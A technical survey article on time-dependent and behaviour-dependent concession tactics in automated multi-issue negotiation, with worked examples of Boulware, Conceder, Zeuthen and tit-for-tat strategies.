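# Time-dependent and behaviour-dependent concession strategies in automated multi-issue negotiation

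## What a negotiating agent has to decide: offers, issue weights and deadlines

In automated negotiation, a branch of computer science, software agents bargain with each other or with people on behalf of an owner. The agents exchange offers until one side accepts or the talks fail. Some negotiations cover only price, but many also cover a delivery date, a quality level or a penalty for late work. Each of these items is an issue, and bargaining over several at once is multi-issue negotiation. An agent's opening offer seldom suits the other side, so the agent needs a rule for lowering its demands. Much of the research since the late 1990s builds on two families of rules. Time-dependent tactics base the next offer on the fraction of the available time that has passed, while behaviour-dependent tactics base it on the opponent's earlier offers.

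Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out both time-dependent and behaviour-dependent strategies. Their example came from British Telecom, where preparing a quote for a customer's network involved several departments and some outside firms, each with its own agent. To hire an outside firm for a credit check, the customer service agent bargained over the price, the quality, the completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. Neither side knew how the other valued these terms or, at the outset, whether any deal existed that both would accept. Time was short because later steps in the process had to wait for the credit check.

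### Offers in turn, against a clock

In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Parsons and colleagues distinguish the protocol (the rules of the exchange) from the decision model each agent uses within those rules. Concession strategies are part of the decision model. They are usually used with the alternating offers protocol, the simplest bargaining mechanism in use. Mohammad's *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* identifies two dominant lines of recent research: designing strategies for this protocol and its extensions, and designing mechanisms that rely on a trusted third party.

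Under alternating offers, one agent proposes a complete deal, with a value for every issue. The other agent accepts, walks away or replies with a complete deal of its own, and the roles then switch. In the 1998 model an offer binds its sender until a counter-offer arrives. An agent that receives an offer first checks whether its own deadline has passed and, if so, rejects the offer. Otherwise it works out the counter-offer it would send next. If the offer it received is worth more to it than that counter-offer, it accepts; if not, it sends the counter-offer.

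The concession rule governs what an agent accepts as well as what it proposes. An agent that plans to ask for less tomorrow may refuse an offer today and accept the same offer tomorrow.

Counter-offers are also the only messages the agents exchange in this setting, so an agent cannot explain that the price is fine but the date is too late. Jennings and colleagues point out that the recipient of a counter-proposal has to infer the sender's preferences from how the sender changed the terms.

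### Utility, weights and the reservation value

To compare two deals, an agent needs a single number for each. The standard way to get one goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, whose model Faratin and colleagues took as their starting point. For each issue j the agent has a scoring function Vⱼ, which turns a value of that issue into a score between 0 and 1. It also has an issue weight wⱼ for how much the issue matters, and its weights sum to 1. The utility of a deal x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the weighted sum of the scores:

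U(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

A utility function of this kind is additive, meaning that the value chosen for one issue does not affect what the other issues are worth (*Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, 2020). It therefore cannot represent a buyer who cares about early delivery only when the order is large. Some researchers, including de Jonge, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), work on negotiations where utility has no explicit formula and an agent must solve a hard computational problem to find out what a deal is worth. Most of the classic results on concession, however, assume the weighted sum.

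A small example will serve throughout. A buyer and a seller have to settle a price p and a delivery date d. Both run from 0, the best value for the buyer, to 1, the best for the seller. The buyer cares mostly about price and the seller mostly about delivery:

Buyer's utility = 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3(1 − d)

Seller's utility = 0.3p + 0.7d

If they split both issues evenly, at p = 0.5 and d = 0.5, each gets a utility of 0.5.

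The two sides have opposing interests on both issues, and the 1998 model assumes this in general. Where interests coincide, there is nothing to bargain over. Faratin and colleagues repeat an example from Raiffa in which a police officers' union and a city hall discovered during talks that both wanted the police commissioner fired. They quickly agreed on this and no longer had to negotiate it.

An agent also needs a reservation value, which is the utility it gets if the talks fail. It should accept no deal worth less. A buyer with a second supplier waiting has a higher reservation value than one with no alternative. The 1998 model uses the term more narrowly, for the worst acceptable value of a single issue, such as the highest price a buyer will pay. The choice of definition can change which deals an agent accepts. A buyer with a fixed price limit refuses any higher price, while a buyer with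 only a minimum total utility might pay more in return for faster delivery.

### What counts as a good result

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. These deals form the Pareto-efficient set, or efficient frontier. Agents that settle on any other deal waste a gain that at least one of them could have had. But efficiency is a weak test of a deal, because a deal can pass it while giving one side nothing. In the example, the deal p = 0, d = 0 gives the buyer a utility of 1 and the seller a utility of 0, and it is Pareto-efficient because every other deal would give the buyer less.

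Researchers report several measures of a deal. The simplest is an agent's own utility, which is what its owner cares about. Social welfare is the sum of both agents' utilities, and the Nash product multiplies them. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the Nash product as a compromise measure that rises with larger totals and with more equal shares. For example, a deal that gives one agent a utility of 1 and the other 0 has the same social welfare as a deal that gives each agent 0.5, but the Nash product is 0 for the first deal and 0.25 for the second.

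The product also has a theoretical basis. In 1950 John Nash listed the properties that a fair solution to a bargaining problem should have, including symmetry between the parties and independence from the scale on which each party's utility is measured. He proved that only the deal with the largest product satisfies all of them. Doubling one agent's utilities, for example, doubles every product and keeps their ranking the same, but it can reorder the sums. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* notes that Nash assumed a continuous and convex region of possible deals. A software domain with a finite list of deals does not meet that condition, and several of its deals can tie for the largest product.

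Two further measures concern the process. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and time to agreement is the number of rounds, or the share of the deadline, that a deal takes. Neither is very informative without utility. A stubborn agent may reach few deals but do very well in them, so its average utility over successful negotiations alone will overstate its performance. Counting each failure at the reservation value corrects for this. Delay is itself a disadvantage, and Faratin and colleagues wanted the time spent bargaining to stay reasonable relative to the contract's value.

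### Bargaining before 1998

Boulware, the best-known name in the field, comes from American labour relations. Judge Kaufman (1969) recounts in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* that a strike in 1946 pushed General Electric into a settlement the company later called a "debacle". Lemuel R. Boulware, one of its vice presidents, urged the company to find out what its workers wanted, work out what it could afford, make a single "fair, firm offer" and advertise it heavily to employees and the public. The company would correct the offer if the union pointed to facts it had missed, but not simply because the union disagreed. In 1960 the union struck for three weeks and then signed on the company's terms. The labour board ruled in 1964 that General Electric had committed several unfair labour practices. In automated negotiation, the name refers to a milder strategy, in which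 an agent holds firm until shortly before the deadline and then gives way.

Economists asked which of two bargainers should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer in 1930, and John Harsanyi gave it a basis in game theory in the 1950s. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied it to software. They coined the names "Monotonic Concession Protocol" and "Zeuthen Strategy" in 1994, according to *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006).

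In each round of the protocol, both agents propose at the same time, unlike in alternating offers. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or makes a new one that its opponent likes better. The talks succeed as soon as one agent rates the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. They fail if both agents repeat their proposals in the same round, and failure is worth 0 to each. If the number of possible deals is finite, the process must end, because an agent can only change its proposal to one its opponent likes better.

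Zeuthen's rule tells the agents who should move. Write xᵢ for agent i's current proposal and xⱼ for the opponent's. Agent i's willingness to risk a breakdown is

Zᵢ = (Uᵢ(xᵢ) − Uᵢ(xⱼ)) / Uᵢ(xᵢ)

The numerator is what the agent loses by accepting the opponent's proposal, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. A value near 1 means that accepting is almost as bad as failure, so the agent has little to lose by holding out. The agent with the lower value concedes, and if the values are equal, both do. The concession should be large enough that the opponent has to make the next one.

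Suppose the buyer in the example proposes p = d = 0.2, which is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.2 to the seller. The seller proposes p = d = 0.7, which is worth 0.7 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer. The buyer's risk value is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.625 and the seller's is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.71. The buyer has the lower value and therefore concedes. Moving to p = d = 0.3 would make the two values equal, so the buyer has to offer slightly more than that for the seller to have to concede next.

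In his justification, Harsanyi treats one round as a gamble. If agent 1 insists on its own proposal and the opponent refuses with probability q, agent 1's expected utility is (1 − q)U₁(x₁). If it gives in, it gets U₁(x₂) for certain. Giving in is better when q exceeds Z₁, so the risk value Z₁ is the highest chance of breakdown the agent can rationally tolerate.

The rule has another property that is less obvious. With a little algebra, Z₁ ≤ Z₂ turns into

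U₁(x₁) · U₂(x₁) ≤ U₁(x₂) · U₂(x₂)

so the agent that concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller Nash product. Two agents that both follow the rule end at the deal with the largest product, which is also Pareto-efficient. There is one weak spot. If the risk values are equal just before the last step, both agents are supposed to concede, and either would gain by staying put while the other moves. Randomising over that step removes the temptation, but the agents then sometimes both hold out and lose the deal.

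Rosenschein and Zlotkin also described a much shorter procedure, in which each agent names one deal and the deal with the larger product of utilities wins. An agent does best by naming its favourite among the deals with the largest product, so the outcome is efficient and neither side gains by deviating. Gradual concession is therefore unnecessary when both utility functions are known, but Endriss keeps the concession protocol on the ground that it formalises how people naturally negotiate.

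In most commercial settings, an agent does not know its opponent's utilities. It can compute its own risk value from the two proposals on the table, but it needs the opponent's utilities to compare that value with the opponent's. Raiffa's model has the same requirement. He showed how to compute an optimal deal on the efficient frontier when both parties use additive scoring and disclose their scores. Faratin and colleagues objected that competitors hide this information, that the two sides may not even use the same kind of model, and that Raiffa's calculation does not account for deadlines. They wrote that "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function", so instead of computing the best joint deal, they looked for rules that an agent could follow using only its own preferences, a clock and a record of the offers so far.

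### How much to concede, and on which issue

A negotiating agent has to decide how much to concede now, which means choosing a target utility (the utility it currently demands for itself). It also has to decide which issues to concede on, since many different offers can meet the same target. Jennings and colleagues list concession-making and trade-offs between issues as separate kinds of behaviour. If price is the only issue, the distinction disappears because the agent can concede only on price.

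With two issues, the meaning of "concession" depends on whose utility is measured. In the monotonic concession protocol, a concession is an offer that the opponent likes better than the last one. An agent that cannot see the opponent's utilities cannot check this, so later work usually defines a concession as an offer worth less to the agent that makes it. An offer can meet the second definition without meeting the first. Suppose the buyer moves from p = 0.2, d = 0.2 to p = 0.3, d = 0.1, paying more and asking for faster delivery in return. The buyer's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.76. The seller's utility also falls, from 0.2 to 0.16, because the seller cares more about delivery than about price. The buyer has conceded by its own measure but is now further from a deal.

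The crudest strategy hardly separates how fast to concede from which issues to concede on. An agent can list every possible deal in order of its own preference and offer them one per turn until the opponent accepts or no acceptable deals remain. The length of the list sets the pace, and the opponent's preferences do not affect which issues the agent concedes on. The 1998 tactics allow finer control of the pace, but they compute a value for each issue separately, so where the agent concedes is only a by-product of how fast each issue's value changes.

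## Time-dependent tactics: the concession curves of 1998

The concession curves behind most later work came from ADEPT, a project that built negotiating agents to manage business processes. The British Telecom case that Faratin and colleagues used involves several linked negotiations, including one to hire an outside firm for the credit check. A sales agent first asks the customer service agent for a quote and bargains with it mainly over time. If the customer needs something outside the standard portfolio, the customer service agent also bargains with the design department over time and quality. The design department needs the legal department to confirm that the network is lawful, since it was illegal, for example, to send unauthorised encrypted messages across France. It may also need a site survey, for which it negotiates price and time with the surveyors.

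Departments of the same company can usually cooperate, but the outside firms compete for the work and keep their preferences private, so the best deal cannot be computed directly. The buyer in the earlier example puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery. If the seller puts 0.7 on delivery, a good bargain gives the buyer its ideal price and the seller its ideal date (p = 0, d = 1), which is worth 0.7 to each. If the seller instead puts 0.9 on price, the same deal is worth only 0.1 to the seller, and the reverse deal (p = 1, d = 0) has the higher total, with 0.3 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller. A buyer who does not know the seller's weights cannot tell which deal to propose.

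A time-dependent tactic needs no such knowledge. It needs the agent's own limits on each issue and a deadline.

### From the clock to an offer

For each issue, the agent sets a range of acceptable values from min to max. At time t it offers

x(t) = min + α(t)(max − min) if it prefers low values

x(t) = min + (1 − α(t))(max − min) if it prefers high values

Here α(t) is the share of the range that the agent has given up by time t. It starts at κ, the share conceded in the opening offer, and reaches 1 at the deadline T, when the agent offers its reservation value for that issue.

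*A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, an earlier conference version of the model by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, gives an example in pounds. A client will pay between £0 and £20 and opens at £10, so its κ is 0.5. The server will accept between £17 and £35 and opens at £25, £10 below the top of its £18 range, so its κ is about 0.56. When the client raises its offer to £12, its α rises to 0.6. Any deal has to fall between £17 and £20, although neither agent knows this.

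The agent uses the same curve to judge incoming offers. Under the acceptance rule described earlier, it takes the opponent's offer y when

V(y) ≥ V(x(t′))

where x(t′) is the offer it would send next and V is its utility for the whole deal. The agent therefore builds its own offers one issue at a time but accepts or refuses a deal as a whole.

### The shape of the curve

Faratin and colleagues proposed two families of curves, both with a positive parameter β that controls how they bend:

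Polynomial: α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

Exponential: α(t) = exp((1 − t/T)^β · ln κ)

With the polynomial curve and κ = 0, an agent with β = 0.2 has conceded 3% of its range when half the time has passed, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. An agent with β = 1 has conceded 50%, and an agent with β = 5 has conceded 87%. When 90% of the time has passed, the figures are 59%, 90% and 98%. Tactics with β below 1 are called Boulware, and those with β above 1 are called Conceder. At β = 1 the polynomial curve is a straight line, so the tactic is linear.

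The 1998 paper assumes that an agent using a Boulware tactic has a narrow range, so its last offer differs little from its first. This is close to what Lemuel Boulware did at General Electric. However, the formula does not enforce a narrow range. An agent with β = 0.2 gives up 41% of its range in the last tenth of the time, which is a large concession if the range is wide.

The exponential curve requires κ above 0, since ln 0 is undefined, and it delays concessions more than the polynomial does. With κ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, it reaches 23% after nine-tenths of the time, compared with 63% for the polynomial. With the same κ and β = 5, it reaches 26% after a tenth of the time, compared with 67% for the polynomial. The exponential is curved even at β = 1. Later researchers have mostly used the polynomial.

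Neither formula specifies which β to use. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) points out that the original work left β as a constant for the system builder to choose, and later researchers have tried to compute it from forecasts of the opponent. Changing β during the talks can withdraw a concession already made, because the formula uses the clock and ignores the agent's last offer. On a price range from 0 to 1, a buyer that switches from β = 5 to β = 0.2 halfway through would cut its offer from 0.87 to 0.03. The freight paper describes the same problem when an agent derives β from a changing price spread.

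### When two curves meet

Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain over one price between 0 and 1, using polynomial curves with κ = 0 and the same deadline. The buyer offers α_b(t) and the seller asks for 1 − α_s(t), so they agree when α_b(t) and α_s(t) add up to 1. Two Boulware agents with β = 0.2 agree on a price of 0.5 when each has conceded half the range. This happens when (t/T)⁵ = 0.5, or after 87% of the time to the deadline. Two Conceder agents with β = 5 reach the same price after 3% of that time. If the buyer is the Boulware agent and the seller is the Conceder, they agree on a price of about 0.09 after 62% of that time.

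Writing s for the share of the time used and p for the price, the meeting point satisfies

s = p^β_b = (1 − p)^β_s

The price therefore depends only on the ratio of the two β values, while their size determines how long the deal takes. A Boulware buyer facing a linear seller pays 0.245, as does a linear buyer facing a Conceder seller, but the first deal takes 75% of the available time and the second only 25%. An agent gets a good price by being firmer than its opponent. If both sides become firmer in the same proportion, they reach the same price later.

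These results assume that both sides would accept any price from 0 to 1. If instead the buyer will pay at most 0.6 and the seller will take no less than 0.4, while each still opens at its ideal price, they must concede an average of five-sixths of their ranges before their offers meet. The table shows how the time to a deal, as a share of the deadline, and the price, in brackets, change as the overlap between their acceptable prices shrinks.

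| Buyer and seller | Any price acceptable | Overlap 0.4 to 0.6 | Overlap 0.49 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Boulware (β = 0.2) | 87% (0.50) | 96% (0.50) | 99.6% (0.50) |
| Both linear (β = 1) | 50% (0.50) | 83% (0.50) | 98% (0.50) |
| Both Conceder (β = 5) | 3% (0.50) | 40% (0.50) | 91% (0.50) |
| Boulware buyer, Conceder seller | 62% (0.09) | 93% (0.41) | 99% (0.49) |

Negotiators gain less by being firm as the overlap narrows. Compared with an even split, the Boulware buyer in the last row saves 0.41 when any price is acceptable, 0.09 with the middle overlap and 0.01 with the smallest. Two Conceders also take much longer to agree as the overlap narrows.

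Sierra and colleagues proved that two time-dependent agents always reach a deal on a single issue if their ranges overlap and their deadlines are equal. At the deadline, each agent offers its reservation value, and by then the two offers have crossed. This proof depends on the deadlines being equal. Suppose the ranges overlap from 0.4 to 0.6 and the buyer has twice as much time as the seller. If both are Boulwares, the seller comes down to 0.4 at its deadline, but the buyer is only halfway through its own time and is offering 0.02. The talks fail even though both would have accepted a price of 0.5. Two Conceders with these unequal deadlines would have agreed after 56% of the seller's time. Since agents keep their deadlines private, a firm agent cannot tell how large this risk is.

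The calculations also treat time as continuous, which matters when agents concede quickly. Suppose two Conceders bargain on a clock with 20 ticks and any price is acceptable to both. The buyer opens at 0, and the seller asks for 0.45 at the first tick. The buyer accepts because its next offer would have been 0.63. If the seller opens instead, the price is 0.55. The side that opens does better because the other side concedes first.

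### Other scarce resources and mixed tactics

Faratin and colleagues' resource-dependent tactics use the same kind of curve as the time-dependent tactics, but with a scarce quantity other than time. They come in two versions.

The first recalculates the deadline T during the talks. T rises with the number of the agent's negotiating partners and falls as the average exchange of offers gets longer. A buyer talking to five sellers is therefore under less pressure to concede to any one of them than a buyer with a single seller.

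The second version keeps the deadline out of the curve and sets

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)e^(−resource(t))

so that the agent concedes more as the resource runs down. With a single seller, the resource can be a constant μ divided by the number of messages exchanged so far. If μ = 5 and κ = 0, the agent has given up 37% of its range after 5 messages and 90% after 50. It approaches its reservation value without ever quite offering it, which can cost it a deal when the overlap is very small.

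An agent can also combine tactics by offering a weighted average of the values they produce for an issue, with weights that sum to 1. The weights can differ between issues and change over time. For example, an agent might shift gradually from a Boulware curve to a Conceder curve as the deadline approaches, or give some weight to tit-for-tat, which bases the agent's concessions on the opponent's.

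### One curve for the whole deal

Because the 1998 tactics treat each issue separately, a buyer and a seller who both use linear curves on price and delivery meet at p = d = 0.5. In the running example, this is worth 0.5 to each, although p = 0, d = 1 would give each of them 0.7. The buyer can do better by using a different β for each issue. With β = 0.2 on price and β = 5 on delivery, its offer at half time is p = 0.03 and d = 0.87, worth 0.72 to the buyer and 0.62 to the seller. The buyer has conceded mostly on delivery, which it cares less about, and the offer suits the seller only because the seller happens to care more about delivery than price.

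Later researchers moved the curve from the single issue to the deal as a whole. In this version, the agent computes a target utility. Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues (2016), in *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams*, write it as

s(t) = 1 − (1 − RU)(t/T)^(1/β)

where RU is the reservation value of the whole deal. The agent accepts any offer worth at least its target for the next round. With RU = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the target is 0.98 at half time and 0.65 at nine-tenths of the time. The endpoint differs from that of the 1998 model. There, an agent at its deadline offers the worst acceptable value on every issue at once, which by its own scoring is worth 0. Here it stops at RU.

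Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a slightly more general form, where the target falls from a chosen maximum to a chosen minimum. Chang calls the curve exponential, but it is the polynomial of 1998. The initial concession is usually 0. In the code that Baarslag and Hendrikx wrote for Genius, a research platform for negotiating agents, this makes the agent open with its highest-utility deal. Agents with the same label can concede at very different rates. autoneg's *Available Agents*, a documentation page for a Python collection of such agents, lists a Boulware with a parameter of 0.2 and a Conceder with a parameter of 2. That Conceder has given up 71% of its range halfway to the deadline, compared with 87% for β = 5.

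A target utility determines how much an agent concedes, but not on which issues. A buyer with a target of 0.7 can offer p = 0, d = 1 or p = 0.43, d = 0. Both are worth 0.7 to the buyer, but the first is worth 0.7 to the seller and the second only 0.13. An agent that picks at random among offers at its target may therefore miss a deal that its concession curve already allows.

Another weakness of both versions is that the agent concedes on schedule whatever its opponent does, so an opponent that can wait has little reason to concede early. Chang trained neural networks to bargain against agents with fixed curves, and the networks learned to exploit them.

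### How often time sets the pace

*A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (Pittl, Mach and Schikuta, 2025) examines 26 papers on two-party bargaining over cloud services. The literature search took place in June 2018 and excluded papers from before 2014. Eleven of the papers do not explain how their agents generate counteroffers. Of the other 15, nine use time to generate them and five use the offers received. Four of those five also use time, and the fifth begins with a time-dependent phase before it turns to trade-offs.

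Some of these strategies stay very close to the 1998 model. In one by Dastjerdi and colleagues, the customer's agent follows the original formulas, while the provider's agent recalculates β for each resource according to how heavily the data centre is using it, to charge more for busy capacity. Chen and colleagues compute three prices, from market competition, elapsed time and the opponent's past offers, and combine them with weights. The survey is much weaker evidence of commercial use than of what researchers proposed. Many of the researchers tested their strategies in simulation, and Pittl and colleagues note that most cloud customers still buy directly from providers without negotiating.

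Agents in negotiation competitions also still use time curves. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an entrant that sets its target with a Boulware-like curve and a minimum utility of 0.5. Late in the negotiation, the agent lowers that minimum to 0.3 if its opponent also appears to use a Boulware strategy. It makes no extra concession to other types of opponent.

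## Behaviour-dependent tactics: answering the opponent's concessions

An agent on a time-dependent curve keeps conceding even when its opponent gives nothing in return. Sierra and colleagues therefore added a family of tactics that copy the opponent's concessions, which they first called imitative and later behaviour-dependent. The tactics are based on tit-for-tat, a strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. That game has only two moves to copy, but a negotiating agent has to decide what counts as an equal concession. The three tactics of the 1998 model each use a different measure.

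### Three ways to copy a concession

Let x be the agent's own last offer on an issue and y(k) the opponent's latest. Relative tit-for-tat copies the percentage change:

next offer = x · y(k − δ) / y(k − δ + 1)

The number δ, which is at least 1, sets how far back the agent looks. With δ = 1, it responds to the opponent's most recent move. *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations* (Lee and Chang, 2008) gives an example in which a buyer raises its bid from $120 to $140, and a seller who last asked for $200 lowers its price to 200 × 120/140, or $171. The seller would have repeated its price if the buyer had repeated its bid, and would have raised its price to $233 if the buyer had gone back from $140 to $120.

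Random absolute tit-for-tat copies the amount and adds some noise:

next offer = x + y(k − δ) − y(k − δ + 1) ± R

Here R is a random whole number between 0 and a chosen maximum. When the client in the earlier example raises its offer from £10 to £12, a server asking £25 comes down to £23, give or take R. Sierra and colleagues added R so that agents could escape local minima, such as a standstill in which neither side moves.

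Averaged tit-for-tat looks at a window of γ moves:

next offer = x · y(k − γ) / y(k)

Suppose the buyer has bid $100, $110, $120 and $130, the seller last asked for $200, and γ = 3. The seller's next price is 200 × 100/130, or $154. Despite its name, the tactic copies the total change over the window rather than the average change per move, which would have brought the seller down only to $183. Successive windows also overlap, so the agent responds to the same concession several times. With γ = 1, the tactic is the same as relative tit-for-tat with δ = 1.

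If any of these formulas gives a value outside the agent's range, the agent offers the nearest limit instead.

The relative and absolute tactics need δ + 1 offers from the opponent, and the averaged tactic needs γ + 1. Until it has received them, the agent needs another rule. In the 1997 version it repeats its opening offer. In their 1998 experiments, Faratin and colleagues had it open and then concede along a time-dependent curve. Matos, Sierra and Jennings used a Conceder curve in *Determining Successful Negotiation Strategies*. In a short negotiation with a large δ or γ, the agent may never start imitating, so the substitute rule determines the result.

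The next table compares the three tactics against the same buyer, who opens at $100 and adds $10 a round. The seller makes the first offer in each round, opening at $300, and will accept no less than $150. It lowers its price by $10 a round until it has seen enough of the buyer's concessions to imitate them. The figures for the relative and averaged tactics follow two of Lee and Chang's examples, and the absolute tactic runs without noise.

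| Round | Buyer's bid | Seller: absolute | Seller: relative | Seller: averaged, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| 2 | $110 | $290 | $290 | $290 |
| 3 | $120 | $280 | $264 | $280 |
| 4 | $130 | $270 | $242 | $270 |
| 5 | $140 | $260 | $223 | $208 |
| 6 | $150 | $250 | $207 | $163 |
| 7 | $160 | $240 | $193 | accepts $150 |
| 8 | $170 | $230 | $181 | |
| 9 | $180 | $220 | $171, buyer accepts | |
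| 10 | $190 | $210 | | |
| 11 | $200 | $200, buyer accepts | | |

Only the seller that copies amounts gets the midpoint of the two opening offers. In round 7 the averaged formula gives $130, and Lee and Chang record a deal at that price. But $130 is below the seller's minimum, and the buyer has already bid $150, so a seller following the 1998 rules would accept that bid.

### What imitation protects against, and what it gives up

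Imitation protects an agent from an opponent that waits. Against a Boulware opponent, a Conceder gives up most of its range by halfway to the deadline and gets almost nothing in return, while an agent that copies the size of its opponent's concessions gives up about as little as the opponent does. Sierra and colleagues recommended imitation for agents under little pressure to reach a deal.

Copying protects an agent against an opponent who concedes slowly, but not against one who opens with an extreme offer. An agent that copies the amount of each concession moves toward the midpoint of the two opening offers, so a buyer who opens at $50 instead of $100 lowers the expected price from $200 to $175. Lee and Chang note that an exaggerated opening works against all three tactics.

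An imitator also gains less than it could from an opponent that concedes quickly, because it concedes in return instead of holding firm and waiting for better offers. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, report this weakness in their own tournament agent, which did not exploit conceding opponents enough to reach the top rankings.

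Two agents that imitate each other can also stall. Under the 1997 rule, each repeats its opening offer until it has seen enough history. By then the history contains only repeated offers, so without noise both agents keep repeating them until time runs out. Sierra and colleagues warned that two tit-for-tat agents without a time limit might negotiate forever.

One unprompted concession is enough to start two agents that copy each other's concession amounts, and its size determines how quickly they meet. If they start $200 apart and the first concession is $10, each keeps conceding $10 and they meet after about ten rounds. If the first concession is $1, they need about a hundred. Modern software therefore lets the user choose the size. *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*, a ready-made agent in the NegMAS negotiation library, has settings for the initial concession and for "kindness". A kindness above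 zero makes the agent concede faster than standard tit-for-tat.

### Why copying percentages favours the buyer

Copying an opponent's concessions in proportion favours the buyer, because the same proportional change is worth more in dollars at the seller's higher price. If a buyer raises its bid from $100 to $110, an imitating seller asking $300 divides its price by the same factor of 1.1, a drop of about $27. If the seller instead drops from $300 to $270, an imitating buyer raises its $100 bid by only about $11.

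Faratin and colleagues found this effect by accident. In simulated price negotiations, clients did better than servers with every tactic, although the researchers had expected the two roles to do equally well. They suspected that relative and averaged tit-for-tat were the cause, so they replaced the behaviour-dependent tactics with three more Boulware variants, and the gap shrank. A difference remained for agents that conceded quickly, but it disappeared when the researchers chose at random who made the first offer instead of always letting the client start.

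The size of the effect follows from the formula. Each time the buyer multiplies its bid by some factor, the seller divides its price by the same factor, so the product stays constant. In the relative column of the table, the seller's price times the buyer's previous bid is always 290 × 100 = 29,000, apart from rounding. The offers therefore meet near the square root of 29,000, about $170. This is the geometric mean of the two starting figures, and the geometric mean of two different positive numbers is always below their midpoint. The seller arrives at the same price whether the buyer reaches $170 in one jump or in seventy small steps.

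Lee and Chang proved that a seller using relative tit-for-tat always reaches the midpoint of the two opening offers before the buyer does. A buyer that imitates reaches it after the seller, provided the buyer does not concede too much before it starts imitating. If the opening offers are $100 and $300 and the buyer goes first, that early concession must be below about $33.

The bias comes from how the agents express the issue. Suppose they bargain over a discount from a list price of $400. The seller offers a discount of $100 and the buyer asks for $300, so the opening prices are the same as before, but the buyer now quotes the higher figure. If one side copies percentages from the opening offers onward, they meet at a discount of about $173, which is a price of $227. Bargaining over the price itself would have given $173. Percentage imitation also fails when an offer is zero. If a buyer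 opens at 0 and then offers 0.1, the ratio is 0 and the seller drops to its minimum in one step. *An Adaptive Approach for Decision Making Tactics in Automated Negotiation* (Bahrammirzaee, Chohra and Madani, 2013) reformulates percentage imitation to make agents more prudent when they have incomplete information.

The constant product also lies behind a convergence result that Sierra and colleagues proved in 1997. Two agents bargain over a single issue, and their acceptable ranges overlap. One agent uses a time-dependent tactic and opens, and the other uses relative tit-for-tat. Whether they reach a deal by the deadline depends on the product of their opening offers:

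- If the imitator is the buyer, they agree when the product is greater than the square of the seller's minimum.
- If the imitator is the seller, they agree when the product is less than the square of the buyer's maximum.

The 1997 paper prints both inequalities the wrong way round because of a sign error in the proof. The example in pounds shows the correct direction. The server opens at £25 and will go down to £17, while the client opens at £10 and copies the server's percentage concessions. The product of the opening offers is 250, which is less than 17² = 289. When the server reaches £17, the client is offering 250/17, or £14.71, and the talks fail even though the client would have paid up to £20. If the client had opened at £12, the product would have been 300 and they would have agreed.

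If instead the server imitates and the client follows a time curve up to £20, the product of 250 is well below 400, so they agree. But the server has already dropped to its £17 minimum by the time the client offers £17. Copying percentages therefore gets a buyer better prices at a higher risk of failure, while it gets a seller more deals at worse prices.

A time-dependent agent can run this test as soon as both sides have made their opening offers, since it knows its own limit. It must also know that the opponent is using relative tit-for-tat, which Sierra and colleagues suggested checking by making a few random offers and watching the replies. They proved their results only for negotiations over one issue between agents that each use a single, unmixed tactic, and they stress that convergence is not guaranteed in general.

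### Imitation over several issues

The 1998 tactics imitate the opponent on each issue separately, which can undo a good trade. In the running example, the buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, and the seller has the opposite weights. Suppose the buyer offers a delivery date of d = 0.2, the seller asks for d = 0.8, and the buyer moves to 0.5. The buyer loses 0.09 and the seller gains 0.21, so this is a concession the buyer should make. A seller that copies the amount also moves to d = 0.5, losing 0.21 and giving the buyer only 0.09. They have now split the difference on delivery, when the seller should have got the date it wanted in return for a lower price.

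An agent can instead copy the opponent's concessions on the deal as a whole, but it must then choose whose utility to use. Baarslag and colleagues identify four options, since the agent can measure the opponent's move by its own utility or the opponent's, and can choose its reply by either measure. They used the agent's own utility for both, because the opponent's utility is hidden and any estimate of it may be wrong.

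With this choice, a large concession by one side can look like none to the other. Suppose the buyer moves from p = 0.2, d = 0.2 to p = 0.55, d = 0.05, paying much more and asking for slightly faster delivery. The buyer's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the seller's stays at 0.2 because the gain on price cancels the loss on delivery. A seller that imitates will not move, and if the buyer also imitates, the buyer has given up a quarter of its utility and received nothing in return. MiCRO, a strategy from 2022, avoids this problem by counting the opponent's new offers without measuring their value.

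Some moves meant as concessions hurt both sides. In *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*, Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov use Raiffa's case of the police commissioner whom both sides wanted to fire. If either side had "conceded" on that point, both would have been worse off. They call such moves unfortunate and cite earlier experiments in which people made them, though less often than a software agent built to concede.

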